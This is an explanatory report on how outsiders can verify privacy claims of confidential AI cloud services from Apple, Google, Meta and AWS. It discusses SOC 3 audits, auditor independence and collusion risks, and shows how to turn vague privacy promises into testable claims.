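A researcher cannot tell from a published binary whether three people attended a key ceremony, or whether a server arrived from the factory without being tampered with. Someone has to witness these events or examine the records, and everyone else has to trust that person's account.

Apple commissions SOC 3 reports for this purpose. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of audit standards from the American accountants' institute. Apple's reports cover the system that checks and certifies new Private Cloud Compute machines. EY (2026), the accounting firm's report on the year to 30 April 2026, describes these controls:

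- At each certificate ceremony, members of three separate Apple teams must take part before the machines can receive certificates.
- Every machine has to pass five checks first.
- Software automates most of the steps, since one ceremony may cover thousands of machines.
- The same software confirms that the offline signing devices have not issued certificates outside a ceremony.

EY concluded that the controls were effective throughout the year and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments. The report lists no exceptions, but it does not describe individual tests or give the number of ceremonies and machines EY examined. An auditor may judge controls effective overall despite minor lapses, so the report does not rule out that EY found some.

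The three-team rule suggests that issuing an improper certificate would take at least three insiders, all of them Apple employees. Each ceremony begins with a check that the software is an approved version, but someone who could get a harmful version approved might be able to use the three teams without their knowledge. An assessor should therefore ask who approves new versions.

EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risks. It also did not test physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the three companies that rent Apple some of its data-centre space. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. It expects them to keep camera images for 90 days, so if someone discovered an interposer six months after a technician fitted it, the images would probably be gone.

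A finding like Sentry's does not contradict EY's opinion. EY judged whether the controls over provisioning worked, and those controls could work even if a program on the certified machines contained a serious error.

A year-long audit has an advantage over a demonstration because Apple can prepare a single ceremony for visitors, but would find it much harder to make a whole year's records look right after the event. But the records are Apple's, and only Apple and EY can look at them. EY wrote the report for Apple, members of its Security Research Device Program and its business customers. Others may read it at their own risk, but under a notice at the front they "may not rely on the Report".

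Apple publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. It had published four by July 2026. Consecutive reports overlap by nine months, so an assessor should not count the four as separate tests. None of them covers the service on Google Cloud, which Apple announced after the latest audit period ended.

### Whether the auditor becomes another possible colluder

Hiring an auditor brings more people into the system, and an assessor should ask what powers those people receive. The effect on the collusion threshold depends on the answer:

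| What the auditor can do | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|
| Write a report | The attack needs no one from the auditor, though a corrupt auditor could keep quiet about it |
| Sign each release before clients will accept it | An attack through altered software also needs someone at the auditor |
| Use keys or administrator accounts on live machines | The auditor's staff join the list of people who could carry out an attack |

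In the example service, the threshold stays at two after the patch if the auditor only writes reports. If the cloud operator gives that auditor an administrator account for testing, the technician has a new possible accomplice. Auditors should therefore use test machines or read-only access wherever they can, and the operator should close their accounts when they leave. Read-only access also needs care, because an account that can reach prompts would let an attacker read them.

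Audits can fail without collusion by the auditor, and bribery is probably not the most common danger. An honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion because the operator chose what to show, and an auditor who wants another contract may understate a weakness.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-level scale for this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models and includes the theft of user data among the risks to examine. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. The reviews described here also fall well short of ruling out deception, since NCC Group had to take Google's word on several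 points and EY relied on untested controls at other companies.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the company they audit, use standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between jobs at the auditor and the company. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. An operator could disclose the financial relationship immediately by publishing the contract terms with the report.

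NCC Group reviewed services for Google, Meta and AWS, so if its method overlooks one kind of attack, that gap could exist in all three reviews. An operator that can afford two reviews should commission them from different companies, as Meta did.

Companies that run part of the service can have the same conflict of interest as an auditor. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare, which are supposed to keep Meta honest, have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users. The users' protection is the damage those companies' reputations would suffer if anyone discovered that they had helped Meta attack users.

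### What the published tests cover

The table sets each service's claim against the most recent relevant test in the public record described here. The claims are paraphrases.

| Service | Statement made | Public evidence | Who can test it | Last test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own processors | User devices send prompts only to machines running logged software | The log, binaries and some source code | Any researcher with the right equipment | July 2026: Sentry published a serious flaw in approved software |
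| Apple, on its own processors | Every machine passes checks before it receives a certificate | EY's opinion, without individual tests | EY and Apple | Year to April 2026: controls effective |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | The same core protections apply | Apple's and Google's announcements; Apple has promised more | Outsiders, once Apple provides the promised access | None |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A rogue administrator cannot obtain user data | Digests and NCC Group's summary | Google and auditors it admits | November 2025: 11 issues, none rated high or critical |
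| Meta's Private Processing | Tampering with the protection stops the service or becomes publicly discoverable | A public ledger and two detailed audits | Invited auditors; outsiders can examine any images that Meta releases but cannot rebuild them | August 2025: 28 issues in one review and 21 in the other, most of them fixed |
| AWS Nitro | No employee can log in to the underlying host | NCC Group's design review | AWS and auditors it admits | May 2023: no gaps in the design |

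The number of issues found is a poor way to rank these services. Meta's reviewers had deeper access than Google's and tried harder to break the service, so a longer list of issues may reflect a better test. The fourth column is more useful to a buyer because it shows whether anyone could repeat the test after the next software update.

No test in the table involved opening a random sample of live servers to look for interposers. Users therefore still depend on the operators' own controls for protection against the attack that needs only a technician and an administrator.

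### Turning a promise into a testable claim

Suppose the example service's website says, "Your conversations are private. Not even our staff can read them." An outsider could not disprove this, because an employee who read a prompt would leave no trace the user could see. The claim also covers only the model company's staff, not the cloud operator's.

A designer can start with the part that outsiders are able to observe, which is what the client does before it sends a prompt.

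**Example – The rewritten claim**

"Our app sends a prompt only to a machine whose software has been in the public log for at least 14 days and whose chip is on the cloud operator's published list. We publish the source code and binary of each release on the day we log it. The log marks any urgent security fix that skips the waiting period."

A researcher can now try to make the app break the rule. They rent a confidential VM, load it with software that is not in the log, and direct their own phone to it. If the app sends the prompt, the claim is false. They can repeat the test with software that entered the log yesterday and with a server whose chip is not on the list. Trail of Bits calls this negative testing and says it could have caught many of the flaws in Meta's service.

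The result applies to everyone with the same version of the app. The researcher can confirm the version by comparing the app's hash with the logged client release. The model company cannot easily prepare for the test, because it does not know whose phone will run it or when, and it has already published the app. The company should offer a reward for a successful demonstration and promise not to take legal action against people who attempt one on their own devices.

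The rewritten claim does not rule out someone reading a prompt from a server's memory. The cloud operator needs to address that in a separate statement, such as "Each quarter, an outside auditor chooses live servers at random, without telling us in advance which ones, and inspects their memory slots." The auditor should publish how many servers they opened and what they found. If they opened 100 out of 10,000, a user can work out that, had ten servers contained interposers, the audit would probably have missed all ten.
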